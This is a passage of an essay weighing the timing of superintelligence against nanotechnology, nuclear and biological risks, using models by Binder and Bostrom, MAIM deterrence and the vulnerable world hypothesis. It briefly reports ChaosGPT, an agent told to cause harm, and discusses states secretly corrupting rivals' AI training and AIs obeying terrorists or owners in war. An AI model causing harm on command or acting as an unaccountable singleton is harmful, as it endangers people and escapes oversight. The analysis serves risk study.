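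The 2008 survey put the chance of extinction at 5% each for superintelligence and nanotechnology. At those odds, if superintelligence would completely remove the danger from nanotechnology, delaying superintelligence until after nanotechnology could not reduce the total risk. If the chance for nanotechnology is nearer 1%, waiting would be better as long as it cut the AI risk from 5% to about 4% or less.

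### How nanotechnology could change the AI risk

Molecular manufacturing could produce very powerful computers cheaply. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought these computers would make AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly. When computing power is scarce, only exceptionally able researchers can build an AI, and he hoped they would also understand how to make it safe. With much more computing power, any good programmer might be able to build one, and with enough, somebody might create one by accident.

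Cheap computing would also let programmers build AI by generating huge numbers of candidate programs and keeping the best, without understanding how they worked. Yudkowsky expected that making a carefully designed AI friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming effort, but that it would become the largest part of the work if computers did the rest by brute force. A project that skipped this work would then finish well ahead of its rivals. He thought humanity might survive this situation with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

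This is a good argument against getting nanotechnology first, although some of what he feared has happened without it. Companies now train their leading AI systems with enormous amounts of computing power, and their engineers do not design most of what the systems learn. Nanotechnology could still make matters worse by giving many more people the same computing power.

A nanotechnological arms race could also rush AI development. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead in weapons within weeks would be reluctant to spend time on safety tests for an AI that might help it catch up.

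The main argument for developing nanotechnology first is that delaying superintelligence gives safety researchers more time. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects them to make only moderate progress until they have the system they need to make safe. They could then test it directly and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, before the work slows down again. If he is right, an extra year with the finished system would help much more than an extra year beforehand. This weakens the case for waiting until after nanotechnology, which might take most of the century. But a finished superintelligence may be too dangerous to study, in which case researchers would need to do more of the work earlier.

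### Whether anyone can choose

In 2000, Joy proposed that people give up the most dangerous technologies, a policy he called relinquishment. Yudkowsky replied that humanity is not united enough to do this. He argued that if all countries could agree to give up AI, they could more easily agree to end hunger. He suggested testing the idea first on nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. If most countries banned AI, the work would pass to countries and groups that ignored the ban and probably cared less about safety, while computers kept improving.

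He preferred *selective support*, which means choosing the technology that should come first and helping to develop it. Supporters do not need political power, and their work can do some good even if few others join them. In his 2008 chapter, he argued that one well-funded group can speed up a technology, but slowing one down takes the cooperation of most of the world, and stopping it takes everybody. Bostrom's term for influencing the order in which technologies arrive is *differential technological development*, and it includes slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up useful ones.

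Selective support can also go wrong, because research intended for friendly AI may help somebody else build an unfriendly one. Slowing a technology is less hopeless than Yudkowsky suggested. The bad reputation of grey goo apparently slowed work on molecular manufacturing, and biologists have urged one another not to make mirror cells. But AI offers quick profits and an obvious military advantage, while those technologies offered neither.

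In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI investment even though both acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe. Investors who face great uncertainty usually do better to wait. In Tan's model, however, each country is trying to act before the other, and the damage from a failure extends beyond the money the losing country invested. A country that holds back alone may lose the race and still suffer the catastrophe.

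Governments can avoid part of this problem by speeding up defences. *Preparing for Launch*, from the American think tank IFP, argues that dangerous AI capabilities will spread quickly, and that too few projects use AI to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers. It calls for public investment in such projects. A government could start without its rivals' cooperation. It would still have to guess which technologies favour defence, and Gubrud's example of missile interceptors shows that better defences can sometimes make leaders more willing to fight.

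### How long to wait

If people can slow AI, they have to decide when the wait has become more dangerous than the AI. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the two. Let λ be the annual chance of extinction from everything except superintelligence, let *p* be the chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity if people launched it now, and let κ be the proportion by which safety research reduces *p* each year. Another year of waiting costs about λ(1 − *p*), the chance that something else destroys humanity when the AI would have been safe. It gains about κ*p*. Waiting stops being worthwhile when these are equal, which happens at

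*p* = λ/(λ + κ)

The table shows the results if the AI risk starts at 20%. The top row uses Binder's example rates, and the other rows show how much the answer depends on the rates.

| Other extinction risk per year (λ) | Annual fall in AI risk (κ) | AI risk at launch | Wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 79 years | 84% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
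| 1% | 1% | 20% | None | 80% |

In the model, a successful superintelligence ends all other extinction risks, and safety research keeps improving the odds of success at the same rate. Neither assumption is certain. There would be less reason to hurry if superintelligence removed only some of the other risks, and less reason to wait if safety researchers ran out of useful ideas.

The arrival of nanotechnology can change the best date to launch AI. Suppose nanotechnology is due in ten years, with a 10% risk of extinction unless a friendly superintelligence already exists. With the rates in the top row, waiting the full 30 years to launch AI would reduce the overall chance of survival to 86%, while launching it just before nanotechnology arrived would give 92%. But if nanotechnology were due in two years, launching AI just before it would give only 83%, because AI would still be nearly as dangerous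 as it is now, so it would be better to face nanotechnology first and then keep waiting. If nanotechnology is more than 30 years away, as Snodin's median date of 2110 suggests, it does not affect the best launch date.

Binder also points out that a government will care more about its own survival than about humanity's. With safety improving by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the AI risk falls to 1%, but a government that saw a 1% annual chance of its own destruction would launch at 9%. A nanotechnological arms race could put many governments in that position. Publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique cut the AI risk from 12% to 8%, such a government might launch at once, when it would otherwise have waited.

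### The argument over slowing AI in 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group doubts that people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but thinks they can slow it down enough for the world to be ready.

Bostrom's old argument is now an objection to plans that would slow the path to superintelligence, because delay means more years of exposure to nuclear war, engineered disease and anything else that superintelligence might prevent. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* finds that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with the other dangers combined, and to increase it otherwise.

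Ord's estimates leave about seven percentage points for all risks other than AI over a century, or 0.07% a year. At that rate, delaying superintelligence by ten years would add roughly 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced Ord's 10% risk from AI to below about 9.4%, which seems a modest requirement for ten years of work. The superforecasters thought the other risks were much smaller, so a delay would add less risk by their figures. There would also be less to gain, because they gave AI a much lower risk.

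Bostrom's 2026 paper makes a different case for speed, based on the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure ageing. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On these figures, if the choice were between launching superintelligence now and never, launching would raise their average remaining lifespan as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

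When he allows for safety progress, the best wait in most of his models is between a few months and a few years. The longest waits come with intermediate rates of progress, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. He suggests moving quickly until the technology is ready, then pausing briefly to use the rapid safety progress he expects at that stage.

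His answer differs from Binder's mainly because it counts deaths from ordinary causes, which far outnumber the expected deaths from extinction. Forty years of remaining life corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5% a year. Replacing the 0.1% risk of extinction in Binder's formula with that rate, with the AI risk still falling by 10% a year, raises the acceptable AI risk from 1% to 20%. The paper is therefore mostly an argument about ageing, and gives little support to the claim that people should hurry to build superintelligence to avoid nanotechnological war.

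The calculation behind the 97% figure also has the uncomfortable implication that a plan certain to kill 97% of people would be acceptable as long as the rest lived for 1,400 years. And the paper leaves out everyone not yet born, although they are the main reason many people care about extinction. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he had planned to analyse how timing affects existential risk too, but had put this off and might never do it. He notes in the paper that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile from that point of view if they made extinction less likely.

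Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, reported Bostrom's conclusion that pausing might make sense near the very end but would be risky. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called it "abhorrent" in the present circumstances to take the position of Bostrom's paper and of a recent one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Häggström was 58 and feared that an AI catastrophe would kill him before he reached 65.

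Critics of delay also doubt that governments could arrange it. A writer in *FP! Week In Review #41* dismissed the plan for 2040 as absurd because it relies on a deal between the United States and China. But Ord said in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the two countries were both possible. Yudkowsky, who once thought relinquishment impossible, now campaigns with Soares for a global ban on advanced AI and the computing centres it needs.

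A badly designed pause could do harm even if governments agreed to it. Bostrom warns that it might drive the work into secret military programmes, or let computers and algorithms improve so much that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. Existing AI would also remain in use during the pause, and it might help terrorists design germs or governments build swarms of drones. The annual risk could therefore be higher during a pause than before AI.

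Nanotechnology could also end a pause in AI development. Governments can hope to enforce limits on AI because training the most capable systems takes huge computing centres that are hard to hide. If molecular manufacturing made that much computing power cheap and compact, inspectors would have to search for it in ordinary buildings. A treaty that delayed AI for decades would need to control nanofactories as well.

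## Whether friendly AI would remove the other dangers

People want to delay superintelligence mainly because it might be unfriendly. If they knew it would be friendly, they might hope to build it at once and let it deal with nanotechnology, nuclear weapons and disease. Whether this would work depends on exactly what they know and how many superintelligences there are.

### Three meanings of "assured"

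Even if researchers discovered a reliable method for making an AI friendly, it would protect people only from developers who used it. A company in a hurry might skip the method if it was slow or expensive, and a few people would deliberately make an unfriendly AI. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, somebody set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but a superintelligence with the same instructions might succeed. The physicist Michael Nielsen raised this problem in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), where he wrote that proposals for provably safe AI seem to work only if good actors build the superintelligence.

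"Assured" could also mean that the first superintelligence will be friendly, whoever builds it. That would be enough if it gained a commanding lead and stopped anyone from building an unfriendly one. Otherwise, a careless rival could build an unfriendly one six months later, and people would be living with both.

The strongest version of the assumption that AI will be friendly is that every powerful AI will be. If "friendly" meant protecting what humans in general value, as Yudkowsky intended, there would then be nothing to fear from AI itself. But many engineers now call an AI aligned if it reliably does what its developer or user intends. Two hostile governments could each own an AI that met this weaker requirement.

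### One friendly superintelligence

The most optimistic view is that a single friendly superintelligence would remove all the other dangers. Yudkowsky claimed in his 2008 chapter that friendly AI with molecular nanotechnology could presumably solve any problem that moving atoms or creative thinking can solve. He warned readers against imagining too little, for example by expecting such an AI to set about curing cancer. He thought the underlying problem was that nobody can program living cells, and that an AI that learned to do so would cure cancer, diabetes and obesity together.

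A friendly AI could deal with asteroids and germs directly, by pushing an asteroid aside or taking a germ apart. War depends on what governments want, and a government could reject even an excellent compromise proposed by a superintelligence. To guarantee peace, the AI would need the power to overrule governments as well as advise them.

Bostrom calls such a power a *singleton*, a single decision-making power at the highest level in the world that can prevent any threat to its position. A friendly superintelligence could be one, but so could a democratic world government or a dictator. A singleton could leave countries to run their own schools, courts and taxes, and step in only to prevent mass destruction.

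A friendly AI that became a singleton could prevent a nanotechnological war by monitoring nanofactories everywhere and quickly shutting down any that began producing weapons. Governments would have less reason to race or to strike first, because the singleton would protect them from one another. It could also stop a lone attacker by noticing the preparations.

Getting to this position peacefully would be difficult. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe two ways a world government might arise. One country or coalition could become stronger than all the others combined, or the major powers could agree to create one. They think agreements to share power are easiest to reach before anyone knows who will win. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling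 everything. Whichever country got a superintelligence first would then have little reason to keep negotiating.

### A century of weapons in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that everything depends on alignment. They expect AI to speed up research so much that people will face a long series of other dangers, some of them before any superintelligence is ready to help.

They estimate that the world's research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce as much progress in that time as a century would at the present rate. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Even in their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows about fivefold a year once it matches the human total, or roughly ten-million-fold in a decade. They accept that slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold some fields back, but still think a century of progress in ten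 years is more likely than not.

In a thought experiment about what this would do to politics, the events of the past century happen ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers might help leaders think faster, but elections, treaties and the training of officials would still take time.

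Several of the weapons on their list would exist sooner or in greater numbers:

- **Germs.** Engineered diseases might spread faster than natural ones, resist treatment and stay hidden for longer before people fell ill.
- **Drones.** One insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.
- **Nuclear warheads.** If robots built most of the factories, industry might grow enormously, and nuclear arsenals could grow with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that today's arsenals could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, a more optimistic view than Xia's, but they think much larger ones might.
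- **Atomically precise manufacturing.** It could make all these weapons and perhaps new ones, such as mirror bacteria or viruses that are not biological. It could also make medicines and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

They expect the annual risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years. They also want governments to use the same burst of research for protection, for example by installing ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs and stockpiling better protective equipment.

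Nanotechnology is one of the few dangers they would mostly leave to a later superintelligence. They expect it to arrive late in the burst of research, so they see limited value in preparing now, although they want at least some people to develop expertise. The mechanosynthesis experiments support their guess about timing, because progress there depends on slow laboratory work. But a late arrival makes nanotechnology safer only if the superintelligences that exist by then cooperate. If several states have one, each could ask it to design a nanofactory and then the weapons to make in it.

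### Deterrence between AI powers

A state might feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence even if it was certain the rival could control the system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make this central to their account of how AI powers will behave. They point out that a state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, while one that keeps control may be able to dominate everyone else.

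Like Gubrud, they worry about technology that could expose submarines and protect an attacker from retaliation. They add that AI might locate every mobile missile launcher. None of these capabilities requires nanofactories.

Hendrycks and his colleagues expect rivals to respond with sabotage, and call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that saw a rival seeking complete dominance through AI would start by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt the AI's training, openly attack the computing centre's cooling or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the centre. Since each side knows the other can do this, both should be deterred from trying for dominance. They recommend building computing centres far from cities, agreeing in advance what each kind of attack would mean, and using AI inspectors that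 can check a site without revealing its secrets.

Hendrycks and his colleagues think bombing should seldom be necessary, because these AI projects are so easy to disrupt. Burying a computing centre would make it take three to five times as long to build, and hackers or disloyal employees could still sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, warns that deterrence by sabotage could escalate into war, and would probably slow AI without permanently stopping it. If companies made their systems very hard to sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. This is a particular problem for Hendrycks and his colleagues because they also want companies to protect their AI from thieves, and the same security measures would keep out foreign saboteurs.

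Assured friendliness would remove one reason for this standoff, the fear of a runaway AI, but governments would still fear a rival that controlled a superintelligence perfectly. It would also remove a reason for restraint, because a leader who thinks AI might kill everyone has some reason to hold back even while losing a race. The side that was ahead would risk much less by going faster, while the side that was behind would have just as much reason to attack.

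### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Keeping the peace between states would not be enough if some future invention let individuals cause mass destruction. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (both harmful and beneficial). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology, and so far they have simply hoped that the urn contains no black balls.

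Bostrom imagines a world in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not collect all the glass and metal in the world. Among billions of people, a few hundred would probably each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what happened.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world with three features:

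- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way of solving global problems together when their own security is at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means at least 15% of people dying, or the world economy shrinking by more than half for over a decade. A black ball could therefore cause a global catastrophe without being an existential risk. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, or that it is false, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

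Cheap nuclear bombs are only one kind of black ball. Another is a technology that makes it safe for a state to strike first, as Gubrud feared nanofactories would. A civilisation might also ruin itself through an accident nobody foresaw, or through many small harms, as it could if global warming were several times worse.

Bostrom considers four remedies. One is to restrict dangerous research, but stopping all of it would be impossible and disastrous, and selective limits may only buy time. Another is to change the motives of would-be attackers, but this would have to work on nearly everyone. If the number of attackers needed to destroy civilisation could be anywhere from ten to a million, and each of the five factors of ten in that range is equally likely to contain it, halving the number of attackers would prevent disaster only about 6% of the time. The same reasoning applies if AI companies'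 refusals to help terrorists stop only half of the attackers.

He therefore focuses on much stronger policing within countries and much stronger government between them. Many aligned AIs could help with policing, because each state's AI could watch for people preparing an attack, but they would not by themselves give the world a way to restrain states. A singleton could both help with policing and restrain states.

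### Safety and tyranny

In Bostrom's deliberately unsettling illustration of effective policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software watches what they do, and officials investigate anything suspicious. He estimated that covering the whole world would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of global economic output. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one person in a million each day, officials would have to deal with 8,000 false alarms about innocent people daily.

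The greater worry is that a government able to stop every terrorist could also suppress all opposition. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A ruler with loyal AI would not depend on them, and could copy the AI's values unchanged for as long as the regime wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a well-intentioned world government might keep its first constitution, including any mistakes, for an extremely long time. A government meant to prevent catastrophe could then be an existential catastrophe itself. Bostrom acknowledges that his remedies have serious drawbacks, but leaves it to others to weigh them.

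Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously, but says the good news about the remedy is that the world is safe and the bad news is that "you now live under Big Brother". He suspects there are other solutions, and asks whether people could design surveillance that protects freedom as well as safety, with outside oversight and very strong guarantees against abuse. He does not claim to have a design. He observes that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done surprisingly little harm with that knowledge. This is weak reassurance, since Apple does not run an army or a prison, and a company's good behaviour is little evidence of what a singleton would do once nobody could replace it.

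Nielsen is more persuasive about why people might not recognise a black ball in advance. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so one intense spark, with a little oxygen to start it, might set the deserts alight. He has not done the detailed calculations. If he is right, the inhabitants would be safe until they learned enough chemistry to make the spark. A superintelligence that did a century's research in ten years would reach such a discovery much sooner. A friendly one might keep it secret, whereas one that simply obeyed its owner might hand it over.

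### Four dangers, under one AI or many

The answers in the first column below assume a friendly superintelligence strong enough to act as a singleton. Those in the second assume that several states and companies own AIs that faithfully serve them.

| Danger | One friendly superintelligence | Many aligned AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological war | It could watch every nanofactory and shut down any that made weapons. It might fail if a state had already built a large hidden force. | AIs could inspect factories and enforce a treaty. They could also design better weapons, and whichever side struck first might win. |
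| Nuclear war | It could disarm every country or protect each from attack. A government might fire its missiles before giving them up. | AIs could spot false alarms and help leaders negotiate. They could also find submarines and improve missile defences, making a first strike more tempting. |
| Engineered disease | It could catch most attackers early and design treatments quickly. A germ that spread unnoticed might still kill many people before the treatments reached them. | AIs could share warnings and screen orders for dangerous DNA. One that obeyed a terrorist could help make a germ, and defenders might respond too late. |
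| Asteroid impact | It could find the asteroid years ahead and push it off course. It might fail if the warning was very short. | Any capable state could deflect it, and nearly all would want to. Rivals might fear that the same equipment could aim an asteroid at them. |

The number of AIs makes the least difference to the danger from asteroids, because hardly anybody gains from an impact. People have already begun learning to deflect asteroids without superintelligence. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit of about 12 hours by roughly half an hour. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a system for deflecting asteroids could also direct one towards the Earth. But such an attack would take years to prepare and the weapon would be extremely clumsy, so a state with nanofactories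 or nuclear missiles would have little use for it.

Disease is harder to judge. Hendrycks and his colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage because a germ can spread while scientists are still seeking a cure. A superintelligence would find one sooner, but somebody would still have to make and deliver it. Filters, ultraviolet lamps and protective suits may be more reliable because they can work against germs that nobody has identified. If there are many AIs, the danger also depends heavily on how many people own a capable one. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that as powerful AI gets cheaper, more people will be able to use it to make weapons that only states can make now. If a few responsible governments owned every superintelligence, terrorists would have much more trouble getting such help.

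Whether there is one AI or many matters most for the two kinds of war. A singleton could prevent either kind by being stronger than everyone else, whereas several AIs would have to persuade their owners to make peace and keep it.

### Why aligned AIs might fight

There is a good argument that very intelligent rivals would rarely go to war. The political scientist James Fearon observed in 1995 that war damages both sides, so both should prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result of fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting. Any settlement that gives each side more than 30 is better for both, and an even split gives each 50.

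Fearon also explained why states fight anyway. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, and they may be unable to trust each other's promises. AI could help with both problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could study both sides' secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. AI could also enforce a treaty by controlling the armed forces it covers. But a state could use the same technology to make threats it could not withdraw, and if two opposing states did this, they might have no way to back down.

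A large advantage from striking first is a harder problem. If whoever attacks first wins 90% of the time, the attacker can expect 90 − 20 = 70. Both sides would then need at least 70 to make waiting worthwhile, but there is only 100 to share. The victim can expect 10 − 20 = −10, so each side also has to worry about being attacked first. To change this calculation, cleverer AIs would have to make a first strike less effective, for example by giving each side's inspectors enough warning to spoil a surprise attack. An even split becomes at least as good as attacking once the first striker's chance of winning falls to 70%.

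The AIs' values could change the calculation too. An AI that counted the losses on both sides would expect 90 − 40 = 50 from attacking first, no better than an even split. An AI that cared about the other country's people as much as its own would gain nothing by taking from them, and would want to avoid the war.

Anyone who thinks friendly AI would remove the other dangers can reply that an AI willing to help kill a billion foreigners was never friendly. This is right in Yudkowsky's sense of the word, and a war between such AIs would be a failure of friendliness. But if an aligned AI is one that does what its owner intends, the war is a separate problem, because both AIs may be working perfectly. The disagreement is partly about words and partly about which kind of AI people would choose to build. A technical method might let a government make an AI that protects everyone, but the government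 would have to accept that the AI might refuse an order to attack. That would be dangerous if a rival had an obedient AI and a strong first-strike advantage, and the rival would have the same reason not to build an AI that might refuse.

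## How priorities change if friendly AI is assured

If aligned AIs might still help their owners fight, people who no longer feared unfriendly AI would have to choose among the remaining dangers. Their work on those dangers would also be more valuable without the threat of unfriendly AI, since preventing a plague does little good if an AI kills everyone ten years later.

### What removing one risk does to the others

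Let *a* be the chance that unfriendly AI destroys humanity this century, and *b* the chance that something else does. Suppose the two are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the other. The chance of surviving both is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Eliminating the other danger raises this to 1 − *a*, a gain of

(1 − *a*) − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = (1 − *a*)*b*

If friendly AI is assured, *a* falls to zero and the same work adds the whole of *b*. The work is then 1/(1 − *a*) times as valuable as before, where *a* is the value before friendly AI was assured.

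For someone who puts the AI risk at 10%, an assurance of friendly AI makes work on other risks only 1.1 times as valuable. Eliminating a 5% risk of plague would add 4.5 percentage points to the chance of survival before the assurance and 5 points after it. For someone who puts the AI risk at 90%, the same work would add half a point before and 5 points after, ten times as much. The assurance should therefore change the plans of people who think AI will almost certainly kill everyone far more than those of Toby Ord, who puts the risk at 10%. In an appendix to *The Precipice*, Ord discussed how risks combine and noted that effects like this one matter little when all the risks are small.

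The multiplier is the same for nuclear war, engineered disease and nanotechnology, so it can't change their order of priority. It can only make preventing all three more attractive relative to doing something else.

But low chances of survival can change how to divide money. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, imagine two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 9% × 40% = 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% instead makes it only 4% × 80% = 3.2%, although it adds eight times as many percentage points. They asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three such dangers. The participants sensibly gave more to dangers that money could reduce further, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers humanity was least likely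 to survive.

Without the risk from AI, this effect nearly vanishes. Ord's figures give humanity a 96.7% chance of surviving engineered disease this century and a 99.9% chance of surviving nuclear war. Reducing the risk from disease is then worth only about 3% more than reducing the risk from nuclear war by the same amount. Priorities therefore depend mainly on how far a given effort can reduce each risk, and the risk from nuclear war can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

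Real dangers may not be independent. If reckless governments are the cause of both, an engineered plague may occur mostly in futures that also have an AI disaster. In the extreme case, the plague would strike only in futures that AI would destroy anyway, so eliminating it adds nothing until AI is safe, and then adds 5 points. If the two disasters never occur in the same future, eliminating the plague adds 5 points whether or not AI is safe.

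The formula also measures only survival. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats Ord's warning that this can be an unfair way to assess AI, which endangers humanity but could also bring it closer to realising its potential. If friendly AI were assured, it would offer that benefit without the danger, so people would lose more by dying in a nuclear war the year before it arrived.

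### The wait for a friendly AI

An AI cannot protect anyone until it is built. Suppose the other dangers together have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, slightly more than Ord's estimates imply. The risk is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, over ten years and about 9.5% over a hundred. The table gives the total risk over the next hundred years, depending on when the AI arrives and what it does about the other dangers.

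| Friendly AI arrives in | It ends the other dangers | It halves them | It has no effect on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The date when friendly AI arrives matters a great deal if the AI ends the other dangers, but not at all if it leaves the yearly risk unchanged. The date also affects how much risk people can prevent in the meantime. A programme that cut the yearly risk by a tenth until the AI arrived would prevent about 0.1 percentage points of risk over ten years and 0.9 points over a hundred.

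These figures are based on a constant level of danger, but disease and nanotechnology may become more dangerous with time. The order of priorities therefore depends on how long friendly AI takes to arrive as well as on what it does once it arrives.

### If it comes soon and protects people

If a friendly superintelligence will arrive in ten years and be strong enough to act as a singleton, people only have to survive until then, and the first priority is preventing nuclear war.

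Nuclear warheads already exist, and Ord (2024) judged in *The Precipice revisited* that the risk of nuclear war had risen since his book came out, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. The New START treaty has since expired. Even a war that billions survived could do further harm in this case by delaying the AI. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% a year, a thirty-year delay would expose the survivors to about another 3% risk.

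Engineered disease is a close second to nuclear war. In an invented example, nuclear war has a 0.02% chance of ending humanity each year, while engineered disease starts at 0.01% and doubles every 20 years as biotechnology gets easier to use. Over ten years, nuclear war is the larger danger, at 0.2% against about 0.1%. But the disease figure may well be too low, because if superintelligence is only ten years away, the AI models released just before it will probably know a great deal about biology. Someone who expects companies to fail to stop terrorists from using these models could reasonably rank disease first.

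Nanotechnology is the lowest priority, since Snodin gave it only a 1 to 2% chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI. If AI helped engineers build a nanofactory sooner, the singleton would already exist and could monitor it.

A short wait for friendly AI also favours quick remedies. If friendly AI is ten years away, a treaty that takes eight years to negotiate would protect people for only two years before the AI arrived. Stockpiling protective masks or taking missiles off hair-trigger alert could help for most of the decade.

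### If it comes late and protects people

If the same AI is a hundred years away, engineered disease should come first. With the invented figures above, the risk from nuclear war over the century is about 2%, while the risk from disease grows to more than 8%. This ranking assumes that disease keeps getting more dangerous. If its yearly risk stopped growing after 20 years, its total over the century would be about the same as for nuclear war.

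Better defences could stop that growth. Ord found the lessons of Covid mixed, since the pandemic exposed weak global institutions but also sped up progress in vaccines. A century leaves time for slow projects, such as fitting public buildings with lamps that kill germs or negotiating a treaty with real inspections. A treaty that took 20 years to agree could still protect people for the remaining 80.

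Nuclear war would come second and nanotechnology third, though nanotechnology would be a serious candidate for the first time. Snodin's median date for nanotechnology, if it is possible at all, is 2110. If friendly AI arrived after that, people would probably have to survive the first nanofactories without its help. Detailed treaties would not be urgent now, but a few people could track laboratory progress and work out what inspectors would need to look for, so that governments would not have to start from nothing.

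Both rankings are for someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction or permanent collapse. Someone more concerned with deaths among people alive today would probably rank nuclear war first in either case, because both groups in the forecasting tournament thought it more likely than engineered disease to kill a tenth of humanity.

### If it comes soon but does not protect people

If many AIs faithfully served different governments and companies, the old dangers would remain. These AIs might also bring new weapons decades earlier, which is the strongest reason to make nanotechnological war the next priority.

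Ord put the risk from engineered disease at 3.3% over a century. Suppose molecular manufacturing has a 50% chance of being possible, which is within Snodin's range, and that AIs will develop it this century if it is. Nanotechnological war would then be as dangerous as engineered disease if it ended humanity in about one in fifteen of the cases where the technology works. Without AI's help, nanofactories would arrive before 2100 in less than half of those cases, so war would have to be at least twice as likely to end humanity once they arrived to match the risk from disease.

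A one-in-fifteen chance that the war would end humanity does not seem outlandish if advanced AI and molecular manufacturing arrive together, as Gubrud feared. Weapons that could repair themselves, build more weapons and pick their own targets might keep killing after the governments that launched them had collapsed, and RAND's researchers listed that kind of persistence as one of the conditions for extinction. The ranking could still easily change. If the chance that molecular manufacturing is possible is only 20%, Snodin's lower figure, disease would rank first again, because the war would have to end humanity in one case in six to outrank it.

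Otherwise disease would be second, because one of the many AIs might obey a terrorist. Nuclear war would be third, mainly because it is more likely to leave survivors, though nanofactories could multiply the warheads.

Because there are no nanofactories to inspect, the useful work is to get the owners of powerful AI to agree on limits early. An agreement to let inspectors into automated weapons factories would help against drones and missiles even if molecular manufacturing turned out to be impossible. It would be easier to reach before any country had a clear lead.

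### Where another person or dollar would help

These rankings compare dangers, but a newcomer also needs to know what other people are doing. Ord suggested that when nobody knows which risks are more tractable, the world should by default divide resources in proportion to each risk's share of the total. With AI risk excluded, his estimates would give engineered disease about 33 times as much as nuclear war. But much is known about tractability. Health workers can stop outbreaks with vaccines, while a nuclear treaty needs the consent of a few leaders who may refuse.

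The available figures on staff and spending measure different things, so they show only roughly how crowded each field is.

- **AI safety.** Stephen McAleese, who has tried to count the field's workers, estimated that there were about 400 full-time in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Around 600 of the later group did technical research.
- **Biosecurity.** The World Bank's Pandemic Fund awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024. Most of this was for detecting and handling outbreaks of any kind. The treaty that bans biological weapons had a budget of only $1.4 million a year when Ord wrote *The Precipice*.
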